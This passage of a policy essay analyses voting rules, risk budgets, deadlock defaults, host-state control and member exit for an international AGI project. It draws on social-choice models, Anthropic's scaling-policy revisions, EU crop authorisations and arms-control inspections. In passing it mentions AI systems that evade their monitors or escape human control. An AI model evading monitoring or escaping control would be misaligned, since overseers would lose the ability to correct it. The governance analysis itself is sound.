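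Splitting a run can also make it safer. If tests at each pause halved the risk of the next stage, the total risk would fall to about 1.9%. The project should therefore pause often, but without giving each stage a new allowance of risk.

Giving each decision a fresh risk allowance counts the benefit of AGI more than once. Suppose a government values success at 1 and failure at −99, and so accepts a 1% risk for the whole project under the tolerance formula. If the project has two halves that each carry a 0.9% risk, the total risk is about 1.8% and the government should refuse to start. But if it applies the 1% limit to each half separately, it approves both. The first half produces only an unfinished project, which is worth the expected value of finishing it, 0.991 × 1 − 0.009 × 99, or 0.1. The government should therefore tolerate only about a 0.1% risk in the first half.

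A *risk budget* limits the project's total risk instead. The members agree on a total, say 1%, and subtract the estimated risk of each step they approve. Splitting a training run into stages then doesn't avoid the limit, because the stages together use as much of the budget as the whole run would.

The project may use up its risk budget too early. If the first two steps use 0.4% each, the other eighteen must share 0.2%, or about 0.011% each. Later systems will probably be more valuable and more dangerous, so the project could run out of budget when it most needs it. Members who want different runs would also have a reason to propose theirs first. One remedy is to limit each step to a tenth of the remaining budget. If all twenty steps used the maximum, 12% of the budget would be left, but the twentieth step could carry a risk of only about 0.014%.

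A budget also counts risks that the project has already survived. In the example with two halves, a project that had somehow completed the first would have only 0.1% of its budget left and could not do the second, although finishing would now be worth the risk. A majority would want to raise the budget, and its reasoning about the remaining step would be sound. But the budget would not limit risk if everyone expected it to be raised whenever it blocked a step, so it works only if the members are willing to forgo some steps that look worthwhile at the time.

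Both rules reward low estimates of risk, but under a budget the project can correct them later. If new evidence shows that a step counted as a 0.1% risk really carried 0.5%, the project can subtract the other 0.4% from the remaining budget, so a developer gains less from an optimistic report.

### Where to put the decision points

Member governments could vote whenever the computing power used in training rises by a set factor. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations would require about two votes if the factor were ten, or about seven if it were two. Computing power is easy to measure, and members could schedule their meetings in advance. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a better training method can make a system more capable without using more computing power.

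Capability triggers track the danger more closely but are harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) found the capability levels in its own safety policy far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It added the relevant safeguards while still uncertain. An international project could similarly hold a vote once its technical board can no longer rule out that a system has reached a trigger, since waiting for proof could mean voting too late.

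A vote before first internal use would let members decide before staff or other AI systems began to rely on the new system for real work. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that members would also need to approve the conditions for earlier tests. A vote before release is still necessary because release gives access to people who may misuse the system. The project could withdraw a system it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, it can't recover every copy.

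Each of these votes concerns a particular system, but danger may also come from how fast research moves between votes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic now thinks policies on deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. If AI systems did most of the project's research, a great deal could change between meetings of the governments.

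OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came nearly two months apart. In an invented timetable, a council of governments might need eight weeks for each decision, with two for tests, two for its technical board's review, three for consultations at home and one for the meeting. The council could just about vote on each release if releases came as often as OpenAI's, but it could not hold seven votes during a three-month training run.

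Good evidence can take even longer to gather. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A council that waited for such evidence would often be judging a new system by results from an earlier one.

The council could save time by approving a range of steps at once, for example all training up to a certain amount of computing power, as long as results on specified tests stay below agreed levels. Or the project could go more slowly. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic can wait six weeks despite having strong rivals, an eight-week vote before a major release does not seem too long.

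### When the members can wait

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) studies how a group should vote on a project that it can start now or reconsider in a second period. The project can't be reversed once it starts. In the first period, each member knows whether it would gain from the project in that period but not whether it would gain in the second. It learns this by the second period, even if the group hasn't started the project. The same quota applies to both votes.

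If the members had only one chance to decide, a simple majority would be best in the symmetric version of this model. With the option to wait, the best quota lies between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds, which for nine members means six votes. A simple majority is then worse than every other choice, including unanimity.

Members take future votes into account when they vote today. Suppose nine governments decide by simple majority, and each has an even chance of benefiting from the project in any period. Each government loses 0.78 per period from the project, and those that benefit also receive 1. If the project is approved now, a government that benefits now would gain 0.22 in the first period and lose 0.28 on average in the second, for an expected overall loss of 0.06. But if it votes to wait, the others may approve the project later, when it no longer benefits, so its expected loss is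 about 0.07. It therefore votes for the project even though it expects to lose overall. Under unanimity, it would vote no in the first period because it could still block the project in the second.

For groups of more than five, Messner and Polborn find that the option to wait leaves members worse off on average, even with the best quota. An extra option can hurt a group, though never a single person, because members don't control how the others will use it. The case for a supermajority still holds if the project is sometimes reversible, but it weakens if members' interests are stable, and the best quota then moves back towards a simple majority. This limits the model's support for a two-thirds rule for AGI, since a government that fears catastrophe this year will probably fear it next year too.

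### When the members learn by trying

The advice changes if the group can learn only by going ahead. Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, models a group that chooses continuously between a safe option, which has the same value for everyone, and a risky one, which is good for some members and bad for others. Members who benefit from the risky option can find this out only while the group is using it, and the group can always return to the safe one.

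Under majority rule the group gives up too early, because an unsure member faces two risks. It may learn that it loses from the change after the winners have gained a majority and made the change permanent, which Strulovici calls the *loser trap*. It may also learn that it gains from the change but see the others vote to stop, which Strulovici calls *winner frustration*.

Suppose four of nine members already know that they are winners. The risky option pays winners 2 and losers nothing, the safe one pays 1, and learning is almost instantaneous. The next member to discover that it is a winner will complete a majority and make the risky option permanent. Each of the five unsure members has a one-in-five chance of being that member. Otherwise it is stuck with the risky option and gains only with probability *p*. It should continue if

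1/5 × 2 + 4/5 × *p* × 2 ≥ 1

so the five vote to stop if *p* is below 37.5%. A single decision-maker would continue at any probability, since it could learn the answer at almost no cost and then choose.

No fixed quota solves this problem. Requiring unanimity to continue removes the loser trap but makes winner frustration worse, and Strulovici shows that any quota can be better than any other, depending on the payoffs. The best outcome requires a quota that rises on a schedule agreed at the start. In his main model, members become more pessimistic when no good news arrives, so the longer the group has been trying, the more known winners it should need in order to continue.

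An AGI project would be watching for accidents, so time without one would be good news. In Strulovici's version with harmful events, a group may stop too early or continue too long, because members that have not been harmed ignore the losses of those that have. This version leaves out the worst case, since each accident harms only one member and the others can still vote to stop.

A laboratory experiment also casts some doubt on the theory's advice. In *Collective experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020) found that majority voting did better than the rule that is best in theory in their simplified model. That rule forbids votes in the middle of an experiment. They suggest majority voting probably did better because people make mistakes, which voters can correct only if they vote again. An AGI project would have an even stronger reason to allow votes in the middle of a run, because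 it may learn then that the run is dangerous.

### When one approval is final

Refusing a training run today leaves the members free to approve it next month, but they can't undo a catastrophe. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2019) study this imbalance in a model of repeated referendums. Voters can stay, which leads to another vote, or leave for good. In each period, staying is worth ½ to every voter, and leaving is worth 1 to those who would gain from it and 0 to the rest. The share who would gain changes at random.

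If only 40% of voters would gain from leaving in an average period, and the next period matters more than five sixths as much as the present one, the group should never leave, even when nearly everyone would gain at the moment. Yet under simple majority it may leave quickly. Voters who expect others to approve leaving soon see little point in holding out, so they vote for the immediate gain and bring about the exit they expected. A high enough supermajority requirement prevents this, because voters then expect any exit to be far enough off that they value staying. Moldovanu and Rosar also find that setting the quota too low can do much more harm than setting it too high.

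The right supermajority is hard to calculate, so the paper examines a rule that requires majorities in two consecutive votes. Suppose the side that favors leaving has an independent 20% chance of winning each vote. Over ten votes, it has an 89% chance of winning at least once but only a 27% chance of winning twice in a row. The drawback is that the rule delays leaving when leaving is best. The paper also proposes making either choice final only if it wins by a set margin, and holding a new vote after any closer result.

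For AGI, requiring two consecutive approvals seems more useful than making a refusal final. A government that rejected a run because its safeguards were poor might reasonably approve it once the safeguards had improved. The second vote would help most if the project ran new tests between the votes, since otherwise the same misleading report could lead governments to approve the run both times.

### Which advice fits AGI

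Messner and Polborn, as well as Moldovanu and Rosar, recommend supermajorities when approval is hard or impossible to reverse and the group can wait. Strulovici finds that groups often abandon a risky option too soon, and in his model requiring a larger majority to continue can make that worse. The case for a larger majority depends mainly on whether members can learn what they need without taking the next step. It is stronger if they can do so by studying the systems they already have. If some dangers appear only in more capable systems, waiting may teach members little, but trying such a system may cause the catastrophe. Strulovici's argument for continuing applies only if the group can survive a bad result.

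A project could therefore use a modest quota for small, well-contained training runs that are likely to reveal something about safety. It could require a higher quota and two separate votes for releasing weights or giving a system wide access to other computers. This requires someone to classify the steps honestly, but members in a hurry would describe large runs as small experiments.

The models also differ on whether a group should be able to vote again. In Messner and Polborn's model, most groups would do better if they had to decide once and for all. Moldovanu and Rosar keep the possibility of another vote but make approval harder to win. Their approach is more realistic for AGI, because governments could hardly promise never to reconsider a training run while the technology was still improving. None of the three models includes the interests of people outside the group, so even the best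 quota in each may be too permissive for outsiders.

### Rules agreed in advance

The members could settle many decisions in advance with rules such as "if a system can evade its monitors, training stops until the monitors can catch it". As with the choice of a quota, they may find it easier to agree before they know who will gain and whom a rule will block. Strulovici shows that if members start out alike and can bind themselves to a rule that treats everyone equally, they choose the one that is best for the group. But if they can fix only the next review date and the quota for that review, they may not reach the best outcome, because whoever is in control at a review will ignore the interests of the rest. The benefit of an early agreement therefore depends on how hard it is to change. In Intelsat for AGI, for example, a scaling policy adopted by supermajority would protect cautious members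 only until a similar majority wanted to relax it.

Anthropic's experience shows how such a rule can weaken. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out safeguards for each capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

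Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

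Besides competition, Anthropic gave three reasons: it could not tell clearly whether its models had crossed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone. For the third, it cited a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". The company could have kept the old structure by making the later safeguards easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's intent. It also credited the policy with successes, such as pushing it to build better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It activated those safeguards in May 2025.

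In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make commitments if Anthropic can't. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the original policy presented itself as unconditional, so making it depend on other companies was a massive change. A promise that its author can revise at will gives other people little to rely on, even if, as Anthropic could reply, the company had always described the policy as a living document. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by July 8. These revisions show how easily the company could change the policy, but not that each version was weaker.

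Even without the pledge, which it had dropped nine months earlier, Anthropic delayed its newest model in November 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that if the company came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". A developer can evidently pause without a binding commitment, but it also decides for itself when to resume. OpenAI had paused training more than once that autumn, which probably reduced the competitive disadvantage of waiting, so the delay is compatible with the view that competition weakens commitments.

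An international project would have some advantages over a single company. No member could rewrite the rules alone unless it held enough votes, and governments could provide security that a company can't. But the project would face the same pressure from a powerful outside rival and the same arguments over ambiguous test results. The members could make rules harder to relax than to tighten, and apply a relaxed rule only to systems not yet in training, so that nobody could change the rule to rescue a run in progress. They should also decide in advance what happens if a rival pulls ahead. Requiring a new vote would be safer than letting the rule lapse, because the members would have to judge whether the rival's system was comparable and whether proceeding would reduce the danger from it.

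## Deadlock, the host state and members who leave

A vote can also end without a decision, and what happens then may matter more than the quota. Suppose new tests during a training run raise the estimated risk to 1.5%. Of the nine governments with hypothetical tolerances from 10% down to 0.01%, six now want to halt. The three most risk-tolerant governments can keep the run going if halting takes seven votes, but the run stops if continuing takes seven.

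The table gives the effective threshold for the same nine governments under each default.

| Votes needed | Run stops unless this many vote to continue | Run continues unless this many vote to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.01% | 10% |

Under a simple majority, the default makes no difference as long as everyone votes. Raising the quota above that makes the project more cautious if the default is to stop and bolder if the default is to continue. Under unanimity, the risk thresholds for the two defaults differ by a factor of 1,000. A cautious government that bargains for a high quota without settling the default may therefore make the project bolder.

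Abstentions make the default matter even under a simple majority. If three of nine governments don't vote because they are still studying the test results, members who want to depart from the default need five of the remaining six votes.

If the members deadlock during training, stopping is usually the better default, because the developer can save the model and resume later, although the project still pays for idle chips and loses some of its lead. Stopping a deployed system is harder, since hospitals or power companies may depend on it by then. The project could instead return to the last version the members approved, unless the new evidence casts doubt on that version too.

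### Modified crops and glyphosate

In the European Union, somebody else decides when member states deadlock over a genetically modified crop. When a company applies to sell one, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses it, the European Commission drafts a decision, and a committee of member states votes on the draft. Approval and rejection each take a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side has one, the committee has delivered "no opinion".

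According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the Commission adopts the draft if the committee's opinion is positive and cannot adopt it if the opinion is negative. If the committee delivers no opinion, the Commission may usually adopt the draft. Exceptions include drafts that a simple majority of the committee opposes and drafts that concern health. In these cases the Commission must amend the draft or send it to an appeal committee, where the member states vote again. If the appeal committee also delivers no opinion, the Commission may adopt the draft.

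Ten drafts on modified food and feed reached the end of this procedure in 2024. Member states voted twice on each without reaching a qualified majority for or against, and the European Commission adopted all ten. These cases were exceptional, as the Commission counts 1,066 positive opinions that year from the committees in its health and food department, and no negative ones.

The deadlock has continued. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) authorised one modified crop and renewed the authorisations of three others, saying it was legally obliged to decide because the governments had not. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026) describes a later case. EFSA published a favourable opinion on the maize in November 2025, the member states reached no opinion on April 27 or June 2, 2026, and the Commission renewed the authorisation on June 29. The Parliament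 objected nine days later, as it had in 98 earlier resolutions on modified crops over three parliamentary terms, but its objections do not bind the Commission.

In a reply to the Parliament about another maize, the European Commission (2026) argues that the law requires a decision on every application and leaves that decision to the Commission when the governments cannot agree. The votes do not show that the crops are dangerous. The European Parliament complains that EFSA did not include long-term toxicological studies or examine how the crops interact with pesticide residues, but EFSA found no new hazard. Some governments may prefer a deadlock, because a minister who abstains can avoid endorsing an unpopular crop and still expect the Commission to authorise it.

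Glyphosate, a weedkiller, has had a similar history. In 2015 EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a probable carcinogen. The governments reached a qualified majority once, in November 2017, when 18 of the then 28 states voted on appeal for a five-year renewal. In 2022 they deadlocked twice over a one-year extension, which the Commission then granted. In October and November 2023 they deadlocked twice over a longer renewal, with France and Germany among those abstaining, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years, until December 2033.

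Putting an expiry date on EU authorisations for genetically modified crops did not give opponents much more power. The authorisations last ten years, but the law extends them automatically if a decision on renewal is late. The NK603 × T25 maize was first authorised in December 2015, so without that extension its authorisation would have run out about six months before it was renewed. An AGI project that lets approvals expire should make sure that expiry stops the run.

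When the EU makes new laws, deadlock has the opposite effect and leaves the existing rules in place. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) reports that a proposal to loosen the rules for crops made with newer genetic techniques waited from July 2023 until April 21, 2026 for the member states to adopt a formal position by qualified majority. Opposing governments could hold up the reform for nearly three years, although a similar deadlock over a single crop would not have let them block its approval.

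If an AGI project copied the EU's procedure for crops, its director would decide after a deadlock. If it took six of nine votes to approve a run and six to reject one, the nine governments would deadlock on any risk above 0.5% and up to 1%. If it took seven votes, they would deadlock above 0.1% and up to 2%. If both decisions required unanimity, they would deadlock on risks from 0.01% to 10%, so governments that demanded unanimity to keep control would leave nearly every contested decision to the director.

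### Two ways to order an inspection

Arms-control treaties have had to choose a default for inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members (three quarters) vote against it within 12 hours. They may vote against it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

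Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so 22 members can prevent one by voting no or abstaining. The chemical weapons rule instead requires a vote to stop an inspection, so 11 members who decline to object are enough to let one proceed. Negotiators called the chemical weapons rule "red light" and the test-ban rule "green light".

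The test-ban treaty also changes the default partway through an inspection. Once the inspectors have sent their first progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it. The drafters evidently thought that starting an inspection, which could expose military secrets, should require more agreement than finishing it.

Starting a training run should need a high quota, but pausing one should be easy. Under a rule like the test-ban treaty's, which requires 30 of 51 votes, six of the nine governments would have to vote for a pause, and they would do so only if the run's risk exceeded 1%. Under a rule like the chemical weapons one, a single government could demand a pause, and seven of the nine would have to object to block it. They would object only if the risk were 0.1% or less.

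However, starting a run and refusing a pause should require the same number of votes. If six votes can start a run but seven are needed to refuse a pause, the members could approve a run with a 0.3% risk and one government could then halt it. If six votes are enough for both, the threshold stays at 0.5% throughout. Letting any four members stop a run would formally give the same threshold, but the four would have to find each other and organise while the training continued. Under a red-light rule, one worried government can stop the run at once, and the others have to organise to resume it.

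Little experience shows how well either inspection rule works. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention no member asked for a challenge inspection. Requesting an inspection means publicly accusing another state, which may retaliate, even when the rule makes requests easy. An AGI project could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing in advance on test results that would automatically trigger a pause, so that no government had to make the first accusation.

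### The host's law and the host's control

A government may have power over the project because the project's facilities are on its territory. ITER, the international fusion project, is building its reactor in southern France. France has no separate vote on ITER's council, because the EU votes as one member. But Article 14 of the ITER agreement requires the organisation to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and several related matters.

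This gave the French nuclear regulator a veto over part of the construction. ITER needed its permission before welding together the sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, because the welding would be very hard to undo. In January 2022 the regulator withheld permission because it wanted more evidence about radiation shielding, whether the foundations could carry the weight, and how ITER would join sections that did not fit together as designed. The seven members could not override it by vote. ITER also found defects in its own components that year, so the regulator was not the only cause of the delays that followed.

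A host with the same legal power over an AGI project could make it more cautious but not bolder. Suppose the nine governments decide by simple majority and accept risks of up to 1%. If the host is the most cautious member and its law applies its own tolerance, any run on its territory is limited to a risk of 0.01%, the same as under unanimity. If the host is the boldest member, its law permits risks of up to 10%, but the vote still limits the project to 1%.

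Besides its legal power, the host controls the buildings, the electricity and the police. If the boldest government is the host and the members vote to halt a run at a 3% risk, it could keep the computers running, which would make the effective threshold its own 10%. A host willing to defy the others can therefore apply its own tolerance, whether higher or lower than theirs, and the quota matters only while the host respects it. The kill switches in Forethought's proposal are meant to remove the bold host's advantage.

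Dividing the data centres among several countries helps if a run needs all of them, because every host then has to allow it and the most cautious host sets the limit. But if the run fits into one country's share, the project's managers could move it to the host with the most permissive law, and a host willing to take more risk could continue alone, but more slowly. Forethought would put half of the computing capacity in the United States, which may be enough for a dangerous run. The members could require every host's permission for a large run, wherever it takes place.

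The case for giving the host the final say is also less clear for AGI. The people living near ITER would suffer most from a release of radioactive material, so it makes sense for their own regulator to protect them. If an AI system escaped human control, people near the data centre might be in no more danger than anyone else. The better argument for using the host's law is that the host's officials can inspect the site and its courts can enforce an order to stop, while an international treaty would probably not provide its own police.

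### Which quotas survive without enforcement

Members, like the host, may refuse to comply after losing a vote. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli ask which voting rules can work when nobody can force a government to obey.

In the model, the members face a long series of proposals. Each proposal needs every member to take part, and each member privately knows whether it would gain or lose. They vote, and then each decides whether to comply. An outvoted member that refuses avoids a loss now, but the others stop cooperating with it. It complies only if future cooperation is worth more to it than avoiding the loss.

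Let *g* be what a member gains from a proposal it supports, and *c* what it loses by going along with one it opposes. If an outside authority could enforce the votes, the best quota would be *c*/(*c* + *g*), which has the same form as Weitzman's rule for geoengineering. Without enforcement, an outvoted member complies only if

*c* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × *U*

Here *U* is what an average future decision is worth to a member, and δ (the *discount factor*) is how much the member values the next decision relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, the next decision counts 90% as much as the present one.

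Maggi and Morelli prove that only two quotas can be best under these conditions. If δ is high enough, the members should use the same quota as they would with enforcement. Otherwise, they should require unanimity. An intermediate quota is never best. Raising the quota from six votes to seven, for example, doesn't reduce the loss to a member that is still outvoted. It only blocks some worthwhile proposals, so the members have less future cooperation to lose. Unanimity avoids this problem because no member is outvoted.

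In an invented example with nine members, *g* is 1, *c* is 1.5, and each member is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the rest. The best quota with enforcement is 60%, or six votes. This quota is self-enforcing if δ is at least about 0.953. The minimum δ rises to about 0.970 for a quota of seven and 0.990 for a quota of eight. Unanimity is self-enforcing however impatient the members are, but each decision is then worth only 0.002 units to the average member, compared with 0.073 under a quota of six.

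How often the members vote also affects δ. If they value next year at 95% of this year and vote once a year, the quota of six just fails to hold. If they vote every month, δ is about 0.996 and even a quota of eight would hold. An AGI project would vote often, which should help. But Maggi and Morelli note that δ also reflects the chance that a member will still be taking part at the next vote. If the members see a 10% chance each month that the project will finish or collapse, δ falls to about 0.90, and no quota from six to eight holds. A government that expects AGI within months, and expects to need its partners much less afterwards, has little reason to accept losing a vote.

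High stakes make compliance harder too. An outvoted government may lose ten times as much from a major training run as from a routine decision, but it would forfeit the same future cooperation by refusing to comply with either. For a middle range of δ, the best rule in the model is therefore unanimity for high-stakes issues and a majority for the rest. The EU similarly requires unanimity on foreign policy and the admission of new members. Transfers from the winners to the losers widen the range in which a majority rule works, although a government may also refuse to pay them.

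The model predicts that governments with similar interests will favour majority rule over unanimity, even though unanimity would rarely hold them back. They gain more from working together, so they have more to lose by defying a vote, which makes a majority rule easier to sustain. That is mildly encouraging for a project among nine fairly similar democracies.

In Maggi and Morelli's model, cooperation becomes more valuable as new countries apply to join, so an organisation may move from unanimity to majority rule but never back. They cite the EU and the body that sets international technical standards as organisations that have moved in this direction. An AGI project would need to move the other way if its later systems were more dangerous. The model doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the issues stay roughly the same over time. Still, members should not count on being able to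 raise the quota later.

### Leaving after losing a vote

In the basic model, one member's refusal blocks a proposal for everyone. Maggi and Morelli also consider proposals that a "coalition of the willing" can carry out, while those who stay out share neither the burden nor the benefit. This version is closer to an AGI project, because eight governments could usually train a system without the ninth. But a cautious government that left would give up its vote and its share of the gains, and would still be exposed to any catastrophe caused by the training run it opposed.

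So its threat to leave matters only if it takes something the others need. Forethought suggests that countries in the semiconductor supply chain could get the United States to negotiate over a joint project by threatening to withhold chips or the lithography machines that make them. A member could use the same threat before a vote. Suppose that its exit would cost each remaining member a share *d* of what success is worth to it. A government with tolerance *t* then approves a run only if

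*p* ≤ (1 − *d*) × *t*

If *d* is 30%, the threshold under a simple majority falls from 1% to 0.7%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require an exit that removed 90% of the value of success. Even a supplier whose exit would do serious damage would get only a modest improvement in safety, unless its machines were nearly irreplaceable.

The other members may not believe a threat to leave either. Once a training run has finished, leaving cannot undo it, and the departing government only loses money. A threat to withdraw equipment during the run is more credible, because carrying it out might stop the run. Leaving can also make later decisions riskier. If the four most cautious of the nine governments left in protest, a simple majority of the remaining five would accept a risk of 2% instead of 1%.

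A bold member that loses a vote can still build the system alone if it has enough chips and engineers. This undermines the basic model's case for unanimity, which assumes that a proposal cannot go ahead without every member's participation, so any member can stop it by refusing.

Suppose that the members expect a vetoed government to proceed alone with probability *s*, that its run would end in catastrophe with probability *r*, and that the others would get none of the benefits. Suppose also that approving the joint run would prevent the separate one. The tolerance of each other member rises from *t* to

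*t* + *s* × *r* × (1 − *t*)

The calculation is the same as for an outside rival. If the bold member has a 50% chance of going ahead (an invented figure) and the risk if it does is 2%, every other member's tolerance rises by about one percentage point. The table shows the effect on the vote.

| Votes needed to approve | Threshold without the threat | Threshold with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 1% | 2.0% |
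| 6 of 9 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

When a bold member threatens to leave, unanimity is only about twice as strict as a simple majority, instead of 100 times as strict. The most cautious government can still veto, but doing so might expose its citizens to more risk than voting yes. The bold member's threat raises every member's risk tolerance by the same amount, which matters most for those who tolerated least. A cautious member's threat to leave lowers the threshold by a percentage instead.

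The formula also rewards recklessness, because the others will accept more risk to prevent a separate run if that run would be more dangerous. Forethought lists such threats among the ways other democracies could put pressure on the United States. They might build their own AGI programme, an "Airbus for AGI", and threaten to cut corners or sell their model's weights to China. In a single vote without side payments, a quota gives members no reason to exaggerate their risk tolerance, but they can still exaggerate their readiness to leave.

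Deep-sea mining offers a partial precedent. Forethought tentatively suggests that the International Seabed Authority lost the United States as a member because it would not adopt weighted voting. In April 2025 the American government ordered its officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, without the Authority's approval. The United States had been only a provisional member, until 1998, so it was not leaving over a lost vote. Still, the case shows that a vote can do little to stop a capable state that has decided to act alone.

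One response is to give such states more power inside the organisation. Maggi and Morelli suggest, without working it out formally, that vetoes might go to the members with the least to lose from a break-up. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020), a later paper that assumes no outside enforcement, finds that the best stable arrangement amounts to giving members different voting weights. Either approach could keep a powerful government from leaving over decisions it dislikes. But a veto would not help a risk-tolerant government that wants to proceed, because it can only block decisions. To satisfy that government, the others would have to give it enough votes to approve training runs they consider too dangerous.

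The members can instead make the threat less believable. If the bold government depends on the others for chips, a firm agreement to stop supplying any member that trains a forbidden system lowers *s*. Cutting *s* from 50% to 5% would reduce the unanimity threshold in the example from 1.0% to about 0.11%. Maggi and Morelli point out that expelling a defector harms the remaining members less than ending all cooperation, so they are more likely to carry it out. Expulsion would deter a government that needs the project, but not one that already has the chips, engineers and data centres.
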